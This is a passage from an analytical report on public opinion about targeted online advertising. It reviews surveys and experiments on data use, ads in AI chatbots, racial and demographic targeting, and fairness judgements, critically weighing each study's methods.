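| Services | films 4, shopping 4, search results 3, political ads 1 | 3.00 |
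| Traits | age 4, gender 3, income 1, political views 1 | 2.25 |
| Data | videos watched 3, purchases 3, location 1, browsing 1 | 2.00 |

Nadia's gap is 0.75 for traits and 1.00 for data. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents had both gaps, as she does, and 84% to 89% had at least one. The typical gap was a sixth to a quarter of the scale's length, and it was widest in Germany.

These figures depend on which items the researchers put in each list. If the data list had contained only videos and purchases, Nadia's average for data would have been 3.00 and her gap for data would have disappeared, even though her opinions were the same. The real list included the content of emails and messages, which is bound to lower the average.

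Comparing a service with the data it uses is a fairer check. Acceptance of film and music recommendations was higher than acceptance of the use of data on videos watched, by 33 percentage points in Germany, 32 in Great Britain and 26 in the United States. For shopping recommendations and purchase history, the differences were 33, 35 and 38 points, respectively. At least 33% of Germans therefore accepted film and music recommendations but not the use of data on what they had watched. These comparisons confirm the gap between acceptance of services and acceptance of data use, although the averages measure it only crudely.

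### Inconsistency, resignation or a wish for less data

One explanation is that people are inconsistent, and want good recommendations without giving up the data that makes them good. Kozyreva and colleagues think people may not realise that the recommendations depend on this data, and point out that most American Facebook users did not know Facebook kept a list of their interests.

A British survey offers some evidence that people find online advertising less acceptable once they know how it might use their data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned it with Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to the ICO's *Adtech Research*, 2,342 adults completed the survey online in February 2019. At first, 63% found it acceptable for websites to show ads in return for free access, but Ofcom's *Internet users' experience of online advertising*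 reports that this fell to 36% after respondents read how advertisers might use personal data. The share who found it unacceptable rose from 14% to 43%, according to Research Live's *Public less favourable towards online ads when light shone on ecosystem* (2019).

That is a large change for a few minutes' reading, but respondents answered the same question twice, with a regulator's explanation in between, and some will have guessed they were supposed to react. No comparison group read a neutral text. The explanation also covered the information websites pass on to advertisers, so people may have objected more to that sharing than to personalisation itself.

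Ignorance also does not easily explain the three-country results. The question about services said that websites would "collect and use data about you", so respondents who accepted personalised film recommendations had just read that these depended on such data.

Another possibility is that people dislike the data collection but are resigned to it because they see no way to avoid it. This would explain why they keep using the services, but it would explain less well why they rate them as acceptable, since they could object in a survey without giving the services up. Most respondents also had not given up on protecting their privacy. About 60% in each country had changed their Facebook privacy settings in the past year, and people who were more concerned were more likely to have taken such steps.

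The gap could also reflect a coherent wish for the same service with less data. *Are you following me?*, a study by the British consumer organisation Which?, found this preference in interviews. Participants were generally more willing to accept data collection by the site they were using than by outside companies. They wanted to opt in, and to give or refuse consent for each method of collection separately. Such a service may also be feasible, since Kozyreva and colleagues cite research in which recommender systems worked as well with less data.

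This seems the best explanation for the objections to location and browsing history, which a film service can do without. It works less well for videos watched, since YouTube's homepage relies on them. But the question about data asked whether web services could "record and use" the videos people watched, without giving a purpose. Someone might happily let YouTube use their viewing to suggest another car review but refuse to let it use the same record for anything it liked. The question about traits asked only about ads, so some people who said no may simply dislike ads. Researchers could test whether the purpose matters by asking about the same data twice, once for recommendations alone and once with no stated purpose.

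### What British people said after two days of discussion

Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020) describes a study that gave 147 people two days to discuss ads and recommendations, whereas people answering a poll have a few seconds to think about a practice they may never have considered. The polling firm held the discussions in seven locations in June and July 2019 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a body that advised the British government. Of the participants, 87 reflected the adult population of their area. The other 60 came from groups of special interest, including 16- and 17-year-olds, people in financial difficulty, members of ethnic minorities and people with experience of mental health problems.

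Participants were fairly positive at first, and many had saved money thanks to a targeted ad or offer. When the moderators asked them to design their own online service, every group included some personalisation. After learning how targeting works, all of them said they were shocked by its scale and sophistication, even those who considered themselves data savvy. By the end, almost everyone wanted some kind of change.

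The ICO's respondents also became less favourable after an explanation, but in the study by Farke and colleagues, people who looked through their own Google activity page tended to become less concerned. Perhaps people find a list of their own searches more reassuring than an account of the whole industry, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The participants worried most that targeting could exploit vulnerable people, erode people's autonomy and amplify inappropriate content, which are concerns that go beyond data protection. For example, a gambler who keeps seeing betting ads has a grievance even if he consented to all the data collection. These concerns are closer to judgements of fairness than most of what pollsters ask about.

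Ipsos followed the discussions with an online survey of about 2,200 people aged 16 to 75 in December 2019 and January 2020. Only 23% expected platforms to use characteristics inferred about them, and 7% expected them to use information about how they interact with others. Young people saw the most value in targeting, and 52% of those aged 16 to 24 said it improved people's ability to make purchasing decisions. Of all respondents, 68% thought public services should use personal data to target services and advice.

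When asked who should oversee personalised content and ads, 61% of respondents preferred an independent regulator and 17% preferred to let the industry take responsibility for improvements, according to Ipsos' research summary, *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting*. This is strong support for regulation but weak evidence of how many people disapprove of personalisation, since people can approve of a service and still want it regulated.

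### Later polls on ads

The most careful later survey of British opinion on targeted ads is *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute. The institutes surveyed 4,010 adults in November and December 2022, using a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes the sample better than those of most online polls. They asked about 17 uses of AI, including targeted social media ads for consumer products and for political parties. Each respondent answered questions about only one of these two kinds of ad.

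More than half of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about each kind. On average, concern also outweighed perceived benefit for both, as it did for only three other uses: driverless cars, autonomous weapons and software that assesses job applicants. Respondents then ticked specific benefits and concerns.

| | Consumer ads | Political ads |
|---|---|---|
| Help people discover products or politicians | 50% | 33% |
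| Invade privacy | 69% | 51% |
| Gather information that third parties could get | 68% | 48% |

Fewer people selected privacy concerns for political ads than for consumer ads. Yet Britons in the three-country survey were far more opposed to personalised political ads than to personalised shopping, so privacy is unlikely to be their main objection. They may worry more about manipulation, or about voters hearing different promises. In the 2022 survey, 46% were concerned that targeted political ads would reduce the diversity of what people see.

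The survey also bears on whether knowing about a technology makes people judge it more harshly. For many of the technologies, including robotic vacuum cleaners and cancer scans, people who had heard of them were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the concerns, but for targeted ads they were less likely to think so. This is only a correlation, and disliking an ad may lead people to find out why they are seeing it.

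The next edition, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. The researchers cut the list to eight uses of AI and dropped targeted ads, so there is no newer figure to compare with the one from 2022.

A newer but much simpler figure comes from YouGov's *Ad-verse reactions* (2025), a report for marketers, in which 57% of Britons said that personalised ads "creep them out". This measures discomfort, some of which may have little to do with ads. In another article, YouGov found that Britons who definitely felt this way were more likely than the general public to distrust the people they saw as most powerful in society (58% against 47%) and to think that banks try to trick people out of their money (46% against 35%).

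People can also expect a practice without approving of it. MediaPost's *Americans Aren't Shocked By Targeted Ads, 88% Expect Them* (2026) reports that 44% of Americans always expect ads based on their interests and another 44% sometimes do. The article, written for people who buy advertising, treats this as good news for them.

The sponsor of a poll can affect its questions and how the results are presented. In February 2021 the campaign group Global Witness paid YouGov to survey 2,034 regular social media users in France and Germany. Of these, 57% wanted no personalised ads, a further 26% wanted no targeted political ads, and 11% were happy for advertisers to target them using their personal data. Global Witness was then lobbying the European Parliament for stricter rules on targeting, and it published the results as part of that campaign.

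YouGov is an established pollster, and the figures probably reflect respondents' views on the questions asked. But the questions covered some of the most upsetting uses of data, such as targeting people by bereavement or illness, which few would defend. Respondents also said what they wanted, not what they found unacceptable. People may not want personalised ads, just as they may not want any ads, and still find them acceptable. Global Witness does not report asking whether people would still say no if they had to pay for the service instead.

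### Ads in AI chatbots

Questions about paying are common in recent polls about chatbots. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adults on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the ads do not influence the chatbot's answers and advertisers cannot see people's conversations. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily. People also tell chatbots things they would not put on a social media profile.

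Most users say they would put up with the ads:

- Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 83% of 409 users in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada would keep using free versions with ads. The sample came from Forrester's own online community and is not representative.
- In Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American users, 60% of those on free versions would stay, 17% would pay to avoid ads and 17% would switch to a chatbot without them.
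- In YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms?*, 66% of users were open to ads if the tools stayed free, and 21% would rather pay.

Opinion seems much less favourable in polls about data and trust. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) reports a Harris Poll of 2,066 American adults, also from May 2026, in which 72% were concerned about chatbots using their conversations to target ads, including 44% who were very or extremely concerned. In a January 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,085 American adults, 63% said ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* (2026).

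Both sides have commercial interests, since Adblock Plus is an ad blocker and Forrester and Zappi sell research to companies that advertise. But the results do not contradict each other. If 60% of a group would stay and 72% of the same group were concerned, at least 32% would be concerned and stay anyway. The surveys covered different people, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why neither "users accept ads" nor "users reject ads" is a good summary.

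Zappi also asked about memory, the feature that lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations. A quarter of respondents said they would keep it on but opt out of ad targeting. These users want personalisation but do not want advertisers to benefit from the same data, a preference that could produce an acceptability gap. Another 27% said they would become less willing to use personalisation at all. Both figures are based on what respondents expect to do, and many users who intend to change a setting never do.

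Some people also seem resigned. Adblock Plus reports a poll in which 150 Americans described their reaction to chatbot ads in their own words. About 14% (roughly 21 people) sounded resigned ("It was only a matter of time"), 17% were annoyed or found the ads intrusive, and 9% mentioned the bargain between free and paid services. The sample is small, but the resigned respondents raised the idea themselves, and a poll offering only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would have to count them as one or the other.

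### The United States and South Asia

Most of these surveys come from a few rich countries. *Privacy Perceptions and Behaviors Towards Targeted Advertising on Social Media* (Kaushik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared the United States with three countries in South Asia. The researchers surveyed 412 social media users in September 2023, with 103 in Bangladesh, 105 in India, 103 in Pakistan and 101 in the United States. The South Asian respondents could answer in English, Bengali, Hindi or Urdu. Meta paid for part of the research.

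Respondents rated their agreement with statements about benefits and concerns on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Across the whole sample, average agreement was 3.83 that targeted ads help people explore and compare brands and 3.81 that they support small businesses. Americans saw significantly fewer benefits than people in each of the three South Asian countries and were significantly more concerned about security and privacy. The South Asian countries did not differ significantly from one another on either measure.

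Kaushik and colleagues then looked for reasons in people's values. They measured four combinations of individualism and collectivism in each respondent, because people in one country can differ a great deal:

- *vertical individualism*, or wanting to compete and gain status;
- *horizontal individualism*, or valuing independence among equals;
- *vertical collectivism*, or putting family unity and group decisions before personal goals;
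- *horizontal collectivism*, or valuing cooperation and shared pride among equals.

They put these scores into a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how much of the difference between countries another variable could explain. South Asians scored higher than Americans on both vertical scales, and people with higher vertical scores saw more benefits in targeted ads. The link was stronger for vertical collectivism (a coefficient of 0.27) than for vertical individualism (0.14). People who scored higher on horizontal individualism were more concerned about security and privacy, possibly because people who value their independence also want control over their data.

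The South Asian respondents scored higher than the Americans on both collectivism and individualism, which is odd. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that these respondents may be unusually individualistic because they are more educated than the general population. Another possibility is that they agreed more readily with questionnaire statements, which would raise their scores on both scales and on benefits. But this would also have raised their scores for concern about privacy, which were lower than the Americans', so it can explain only part of the result.

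The evidence on religion is weaker. Muslims saw more benefits than Christians, and more than a combined group of Jains, Sikhs and Buddhists. However, Muslims made up 93% of the Pakistani respondents and 83% of the Bangladeshi ones, while only five Americans were Muslim and most Christians were American. Comparing Muslims with Christians is therefore largely another comparison between South Asia and the United States. The combined group had only about a dozen members.

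Samples of about 100 people per country are also too small to give precise national figures. Even with a perfectly random sample of 100, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such results would have a margin of about 14. Samples of this size can reveal a large difference between Americans and South Asians, but finding no difference between Indians and Pakistanis does not show that the two groups agree.

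The samples also differed in age and education. Nearly half the Americans were 55 or older, compared with between 10% and 15% in the other countries. About 10% of the Americans had a master's or professional degree, compared with 48% of the Indians. When Kaushik and colleagues added age to the model, it explained some of the differences, though culture and religion still played a part. The survey is decent evidence that educated, mostly young social media users in South Asia view targeted ads more favourably than an older group of Americans does, but it doesn't support broader claims about South Asia's 1.9 billion people.

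Sharma, Kaushik and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people in Bangladesh and India for *User Perceptions and Experiences of Targeted Ads on Social Media Platforms*. When looking at ads, participants often cared more about discounts than product quality. Many preferred control over ads to explanations of them, although most rarely used the ad settings. Some tried to control ads by changing app permissions on their phones.

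Participants worried about fraudulent ads and about losing privacy when people share a device. If a woman searches for a pregnancy test on the family phone, the next person to use it may see an ad for one. Western pollsters usually ask whether a company should have someone's data, and would miss this problem. Fraud may also deserve more attention everywhere. It was the highest-rated of the security and privacy concerns in the four-country survey, averaging 3.64, but the three-country survey, which was about privacy and personalisation, had no question on fraud.

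### Acceptable for oneself and fair to others

Most of these surveys measure acceptability, concern, discomfort or willingness to keep using a service. Few ask directly about fairness, though some questions come close. In the Global Witness poll, 74% wanted independent audits to make sure social media algorithms do not contribute to disinformation, hate or discrimination. The question combined three problems, so a respondent who cared only about disinformation would also have said yes. Kaushik and colleagues found an average concern of 3.45 out of 5 about ads that target people by traits such as age, gender and race. This is moderate concern, but the question did not distinguish between worries about privacy, stereotypes and who would miss out.

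The questions are also mostly about respondents' own data and the ads they receive themselves. The 57% of Americans who accepted the use of their ethnicity for personalised ads were answering as people who would receive an ad. They may have pictured a shampoo for their hair type rather than a rental flat advertised only to people of another race.

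## Experiments on ads that leave out a racial group

In *Exploring User Perceptions of Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, Plane, Redmiles and colleagues (2017) described to respondents a job ad that people of one race saw more often than everyone else. Overall, 44% of respondents were moderately or very concerned. Respondents objected more when a company had selected the audience by race than when the difference came from people's browsing, but their views did not depend on whether a human or an algorithm had decided.

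But browsing can indicate race, so the people who excused the browsing version may have seen a moral difference or may not have realised this. In a later survey about ads for food assistance, most Americans would accept fewer applicants if more of the applicants were Spanish speakers, even though nobody had meant to exclude Spanish speakers.

### One job ad in 24 versions

Respondents read about Systemy, an invented local technology firm that wants to hire. Systemy pays Bezo Media, an advertising network, to place its job ad on a local news website. Respondents then read an explanation of how the ad reached its audience, followed by the result that "the ad is shown more frequently to" people of one race than to others. The other groups still see the ad, but less often.

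The researchers varied four details:

| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Race that saw the ad more often | Asian, Black or white |
| Explanation | Demographic targeting or online behaviour |
| Company that decided | Systemy or Bezo Media |
| Who or what decided there | A human or an algorithm |

The vignette experiment used 24 combinations of details, and each respondent read one. In a behavioural version, for example, Asian people see the ad more often because they visit technology job sites more often than others do. This design let the researchers tell which detail affected the answers.

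*Reactions Regarding Online Discrimination and Ad Profiles*, a master's thesis by Plane (2017), describes how the team arrived at this design. In August and September 2016, they ran a pilot with 988 people and a much wider set of stories, in which the favoured group might share a race, a political affiliation or a health condition. Some of the explanations came from *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014), which had found that Google showed ads for coaching for high-paying jobs to men more than to women. The stories about race divided respondents most, so the team kept only those, hoping that stronger reactions would make it easier to see which explanations mattered. The 44% therefore reflects reactions to an especially provocative kind of unequal ad, and concern about targeted advertising in general could be much lower.

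The team used a second pilot, with 192 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, to choose a statistical model. They then tested that model on 924 new people, 534 from Mechanical Turk and 390 from Survey Sampling International (SSI), a commercial survey panel. (These counts add up to slightly more than the 2,086 in the published paper.) Fixing the model in advance matters because researchers who try many models on the same answers will eventually find something that looks significant.

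### How much the explanation mattered

Respondents rated the situation on a four-point scale from "not a problem" to "a serious problem". The median answer was "moderate problem" when the explanation was demographic targeting and "minor problem" when it was behavioural targeting. Even with the behavioural explanation, 34.2% rated the problem as moderate or serious.

Plane reports an odds ratio of 0.48 for calling the result at least a moderate problem when the explanation is browsing behaviour rather than demographics. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 52 of every 100 people who read a demographic explanation call the result at least a moderate problem. Their odds are 52 to 48, or about 1.08. Multiplying by 0.48 gives odds of 0.52 for people who read about browsing, which is a share of 34% (0.52 divided by 1.52). This is almost exactly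 the share in the survey, so the assumed 52% must be close.

The thesis describes the odds ratio of 0.48 as "48% as likely", which overstates the effect. In this example, the odds fall by about half, but the share of people who see at least a moderate problem falls by only about a third, from 52% to 34%.

The other odds ratios read the same way, with a number above 1 meaning that people found the problem more serious:

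| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Ad favoured Black people, not white people | 0.58 |
| Ad favoured Asian people, not white people | 0.55 |
| Respondent was Black, not white | 2.39 |
| Respondent was one year older | 0.98 |
| Respondent came from SSI, not Mechanical Turk | 2.58 |

The ratio for age is close to 1 for a single year, but it compounds to about 0.45 over 40 years. The gap between a 25-year-old respondent and a 65-year-old one was therefore about as large as the gap between the two explanations.

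The difference between the panels was larger still. The 44% would have been higher with more respondents from SSI and lower with more from Mechanical Turk, so it is a poor guide to how many Americans were concerned. The comparison between explanations is more reliable, because the researchers accounted for the differences between panels and found the same pattern in both pilots.

Black respondents saw the problem as more serious than white respondents did, and were less likely to say that Systemy or Bezo Media had behaved ethically (odds ratios of 0.42 and 0.48). Asian respondents were also less likely than white respondents to say that Bezo Media had behaved ethically (0.39). This may be because these groups have more experience of discrimination in hiring, though the survey had no question about this.

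It is harder to say why people were more lenient when the ad favoured Black or Asian people. Plane suggests that Americans widely accept affirmative action, the policy of giving some preference to racial minorities in jobs and education. Yet in the food assistance survey, only 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported it in the workplace. Respondents may have felt that the ad made up for a disadvantage, but this explanation fits Asian people poorly because they already hold many American technology jobs. Some respondents may have given the answer that sounded decent, a risk acknowledged in the thesis.

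The experiment had no version in which all races saw the ad equally often, so it can compare reasons for an unequal result but can't measure how much the inequality itself bothered people. The researchers also didn't ask whether the targeting was fair. Participants might have taken "problem" to mean unfair or bad for Systemy's recruitment, although the questions about ethics make the moral reading more likely.

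### Blaming the algorithm

Plane and colleagues compared people's reactions to a human's decision and an algorithm's. They had expected a difference, but found no significant one in how serious people thought the problem was, whom they held responsible or who they thought had behaved ethically.

Some respondents may have skimmed past the word "algorithm". They held the company that had made the decision more responsible, so they did notice which company it was, but they could have done so without registering who or what made the decision there. Still, the two pilots also gave no strong evidence of a difference, and the main survey was large enough that it would probably have detected an effect half the size of the one for browsing, though it could have missed a small one. The result also fits the Mechanical Turk experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which workers' ratings hardly depended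 on whether staff reviewed the algorithm's decisions.

Plane and colleagues conclude that companies gain little by blaming the algorithmic nature of advertising. Datta, Tschantz and Datta had already argued that an algorithm can be amoral and still affect society, and the public seems to agree. But a company could describe the same software by saying "We showed the ad to people who visit technology job sites." This would attribute the targeting to people's behaviour, an explanation that did reduce objections in this experiment.

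### Who is responsible

Respondents also judged the four parties to the ad separately. The user here is the person who sees it.

| | Not at all responsible | Behaved ethically |
|---|---|---|
| User | 64% | 76% |
| Local news website | 41% | 58% |
| Systemy, the advertiser | 17% | 49% |
| Bezo Media, the ad network | 15% | 40.5% |

Few people thought the advertiser or the network had no responsibility, yet nearly half thought the advertiser had behaved ethically. Many seem to have believed that a company could help cause an unequal result without doing wrong. The median ethics rating for both companies was neutral. The race that the ad favoured affected how ethical people thought the two companies were, but it had little effect on how they assigned responsibility.

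The behavioural explanation reduced the responsibility people assigned to both companies and the news website, and increased what they assigned to the user. This is odd, because the difference between races comes from the habits of a great many people, and one user's browsing can't create it. A Black engineer who reads the local news has no control over how often other Black people visit job sites.

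In the main survey, 88% of respondents said that something like the invented story definitely or probably could happen. The team had added this question because some people who tried out an early draft in interviews doubted that it could. The result makes it less likely that the mild reactions came from disbelief.

### When browsing stands in for race

A proxy is information that reveals a trait without naming it. A postcode can be a proxy for race in a segregated city, and so can browsing history if people of different races tend to visit different sites. Ad targeting that uses these proxies can still differ by race even if race isn't in the data.

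According to Brookings' *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook*, Facebook's Special Ad Audiences tool for housing, job and credit ads found people whose online behaviour resembled that of an advertiser's existing customers, without considering age, gender or ZIP code. *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* reports that the audiences could still be skewed towards one race, and were more skewed when the customer list consisted of people with racially stereotypical names or ZIP codes. Speicher and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* that tests for discrimination should be based on who receives an ad, whatever data the advertiser used.

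Respondents who excused the behavioural version were not necessarily mistaken, even though they were too lenient by that standard, since the ad reached the races as unequally as in the demographic version. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, distinguish several ways in which race can enter the targeting of a job ad. An advertiser can select by race openly, or choose a proxy in order to select by race. It can also use data for some other reason, either knowing that they correlate with race or not knowing. The behavioural story about Systemy reads most naturally as one of the last two cases, and it is reasonable to judge a company less harshly if it didn't set out to select by race.

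The two kinds of targeting also treat individuals differently. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 Asian and 1,000 Black adults, 200 of the Asian adults and 100 of the Black adults visit technology job sites. An ad shown to every visitor reaches Asian people at twice the rate, but it reaches all 100 Black visitors. If Systemy instead shows the ad to 200 Asian people and 100 Black people chosen without regard to browsing, the totals are the same, but most of the Black visitors miss it. Someone who cares whether interested people hear about the job has good reason to prefer targeting by browsing.

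The behavioural story linked browsing to race and identified which race saw more of the ad, so respondents who read it properly could see that browsing was a proxy for race.

It left out why the browsing differed. If Black people visit technology job sites less because they have learned that the firms there seldom hire them, the ad extends that old disadvantage to anyone who might have applied. Respondents who assumed that the groups simply had different interests would have missed this. Respondents assigned extra responsibility to the user, which suggests that some did see browsing as a free choice.

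People may also be slow to suspect a proxy that nobody points out. For *Intuitions, Analytics, and Killing Ants*, Warshaw, Taft and Woodruff (2016) interviewed American adults with a high-school education. According to Plane, they did not believe that companies could draw in-depth conclusions about them, and they attributed targeting to stereotypes or straightforward intuitions. This may still be consistent with the Pew survey in which 84% of social media users thought platforms could easily work out their race. A person can believe that a platform knows her race without wondering whether an ad aimed at visitors to job sites is, in effect, aimed at white people.

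Respondents' leniency in this experiment seems to reflect a considered view about intent, though they may not have thought much about why browsing differs by race. The result doesn't show that the public accepts proxies on real platforms, where nobody tells people which race visits which site. An experiment could separate the effects of intent and missing background knowledge by adding one version in which Systemy chooses to target by job-site visits because it knows that this favours one race, and another that explains why the browsing differs. If concern rose to the level for demographic targeting, the original leniency would have depended on what respondents didn't know.

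There seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026. The participants' answers are about ten years old, and people have since heard far more about biased algorithms, so the result for algorithms probably most needs repeating.

### Paying more to reach Spanish speakers

A group can also miss an ad because its members cost more to reach. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, asked Americans what an advertiser should do about this. They used the real case of GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance. It was spending about $400 a day on Google search ads in San Diego County. About 23% of adults below the poverty line there spoke mainly Spanish at home, but only about 7% of the applicants who came through the ads were Spanish speakers.

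In trials in September and October 2020, an application through the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one through the English campaign under one of Google's automatic bidding methods, and 1.4 times as much under another. With the first method, the researchers estimated what the daily budget would buy:

| Share of budget on Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total |
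|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

By the same calculation, spending about 40% of the budget on Spanish ads would bring Spanish speakers' share of applicants close to 23%, their share of the poor. There would be about 31 applicants a day, about eight (a fifth) fewer than the maximum.

The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the 1,532 who passed checks of attention and understanding. They randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of costs. Two sets came from the trials, and the other three were invented, including two that made English speakers the expensive group. Each set had six ways of dividing the budget, and respondents chose between the two options in each of the 15 possible pairs. The option a person chose most often counted as their favourite.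 If options tied, the researchers counted the one with fewer Spanish speakers, which biased the results against their own conclusion.

They then weighted the answers to match the American population. For the two real sets of costs, the table shows how many people preferred the option with the most applicants.

| Preferred the most applicants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| To all other options, lower cost | 26% | 46% |
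| To all other options, higher cost | 27% | 48% |
| To the proportional option alone, lower cost | 31% | 49% |
| To the proportional option alone, higher cost | 37% | 58% |

Most people in both parties were thus willing to give up some applications so that more Spanish speakers would apply. The majority among Republicans is uncertain, because it is narrow and each group included only about 150 of them. But when full proportionality meant losing more applications, most Republicans preferred the largest total (lower half of the table).

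A different question reversed the result. When asked whether to recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three or six, depending on the group), most Democrats and most Republicans chose the English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues argue that this question suits the problem poorly, since an advertiser divides a budget among many people and can compromise. That is fair, and many respondents did choose a compromise when they could. But the trade-off in this question was also steeper. In the table above, moving the whole budget to Spanish ads loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, about three for one, while respondents given those costs had to choose between six English speakers and one Spanish speaker.

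Some of the apparent support for efficiency may have been a preference for English speakers. When the researchers reversed the costs, Republicans were still the group most likely to favour the option with the most English speakers, even though it now produced the fewest applicants.

People may not weigh trade-offs unprompted. Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, found that the public generally judges programmes intuitively, without explicit trade-offs. The food assistance survey shows what people choose after someone has calculated the trade-offs for them, and it leaves out the quarter of recruits who failed the checks. It was conducted only in English, although Hispanic Spanish speakers and people who had received food assistance answered much like everyone else. Koenecke and colleagues add that some people may have favoured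 Spanish speakers as the underdog or tried to please the researchers.

GetCalFresh responded to the results by moving its Google budget towards the 23% share. The results are harder to apply to an employer's job ad, because the respondents were dividing a non-profit's money, stood to lose nothing themselves, and were judging language, not race. Even so, their answers suggest that the leniency towards Systemy has limits. Most respondents wanted a different result even though nobody had aimed the food assistance ads away from Spanish speakers, which presumably softened the blame. A person could likewise excuse Systemy for following people's browsing and still want it to pay for ads that reach more Black applicants. Neither team asked the same respondents both questions.

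## Experiments on ads aimed by race, gender, age, income or place

People tend to judge an ad as less fair when a company aims it at one race, gender, age group, income level or place than when the company advertises to everybody. Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting*, tested this in 14 experiments with 9,399 participants, 13 supplemental studies with 7,065, and two Facebook campaigns that reached 513,151 users. Most of the targeted ads still scored on the fair side of the scale's midpoint, but targeting by race with no reason given scored on the unfair side.

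The gap shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the company had a good reason for its choice, had little money to spend or was following standard practice. Participants judged targeting by past purchases to be about as fair as advertising to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with surveys in which most people reject the use of browsing history.

Unlike the job-ad experiment by Plane and colleagues, all 14 experiments included a version with broad advertising, so they can show how much the targeting itself bothered people.

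### Relevance, control and intent

Shaddy and colleagues explain these judgements with a model built on three questions that people might ask about a targeted ad:

- *Relevance*: does belonging to the group say anything about what a person wants?
- *Controllability*: can people decide for themselves whether they belong to it?
- *Intentionality*: did the company knowingly bring about a result it could have avoided?

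In the model, treating groups differently looks like discrimination if the trait is irrelevant, uncontrollable or both. If the discrimination also looks intentional, people judge the ad as less fair and think less of the brand. Suppose a large bank advertises a savings account only to men. Being a man has little to do with wanting to save, women cannot easily join the group, and the bank could afford to reach everyone, so excluding women looks intentional. A village garage that advertises winter tyres only in the nearby mountains does better on relevance, control and apparent intent.

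The first two questions come from research on hiring by Tomova Shakur and Phillips. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Tomova Shakur describes nine studies, including one in which 1,500 American adults considered hiring decisions based on one of 15 traits. People thought a trait fairer to use if they saw it as controllable and relevant to most jobs. When the two conflicted, relevance counted for more. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *When Discrimination Meets Meritocracy*, this led people to think it fair to use some legally protected traits, such as age and disability.

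The advertising model's definition of discrimination ("irrelevant and/or uncontrollable") suggests that people should object to the use of a trait that nobody can change, even if it is relevant. The hiring research suggests that many won't, and the experiments on bandages and snacks described below support this.

### Learning why an ad appeared

In October 2024, 576 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined seeing a Facebook ad for a new alcoholic seltzer and clicking on "Why am I seeing this ad?" Half read that they were shown the ad because of their "gender, age, and/or race", and the rest read that they were shown it as members of the general public. They then rated how fair, appropriate and acceptable the advertising strategy was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (very).

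The average rating was 5.67 for demographic targeting and 6.85 for broad advertising. The difference is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the broad group would give a higher rating than one from the demographic group about 64% of the time. The effect is clear, but the two groups' ratings overlapped considerably.

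These figures average the answers to three questions, including one about acceptability, which surveys often measure separately from fairness. The distinction hardly mattered here, because participants gave nearly the same answer to all three. That may be because the questions appeared together and all concerned the strategy rather than the data behind it.

Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, misreported this result in a press release. According to the release, fairness fell from around 76% to less than 65% for a McDonald's ad with a race-based explanation. But the percentages seem to come from dividing the seltzer ad's average scores by nine. Readers could mistake them for shares of people who found the ad fair, which the researchers did not report.

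A second group of 571 workers saw the same seltzer ad and rated how the strategy affected their willingness to buy and recommend the drink and their impression of the company, from 1 (definitely worse) to 9 (definitely better). The average was 4.18 for demographic targeting and 4.64 for broad advertising. Both are below the midpoint of 5, so even the explanation that mentioned the general public did not improve views of the brand on average.

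The third experiment, with 778 workers, did use a McDonald's ad. Participants chose whether they would receive a $100 McDonald's gift card or a $50 Amazon one if they won a prize draw. Among those who had read about demographic targeting, 24.4% chose the McDonald's card, compared with 31.3% of those who had read about broad advertising. This is better evidence than a rating because the choice could cost someone money. But only one participant would win, and everybody had just answered questions about whether the strategy put them off McDonald's, which may have encouraged them to make a choice consistent with their answers. The size of the difference is also uncertain. If the two groups were about equal in size, it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points.

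### Guessing the audience from pictures and media

People see most ads without reading any explanation of who they are aimed at, so the next four experiments left participants to infer the audience. In two, participants saw a bank ad in which only the picture varied. In the other two, they read an invented news article about where a company would advertise, modelled on real reports about Toyota and PepsiCo.

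| What suggested the audience | Participants | Targeted | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank ad showing people of one race or several | 397 | 6.49 | 7.57 |
| Bank ad showing people of one gender or more | 401 | 6.28 | 7.67 |
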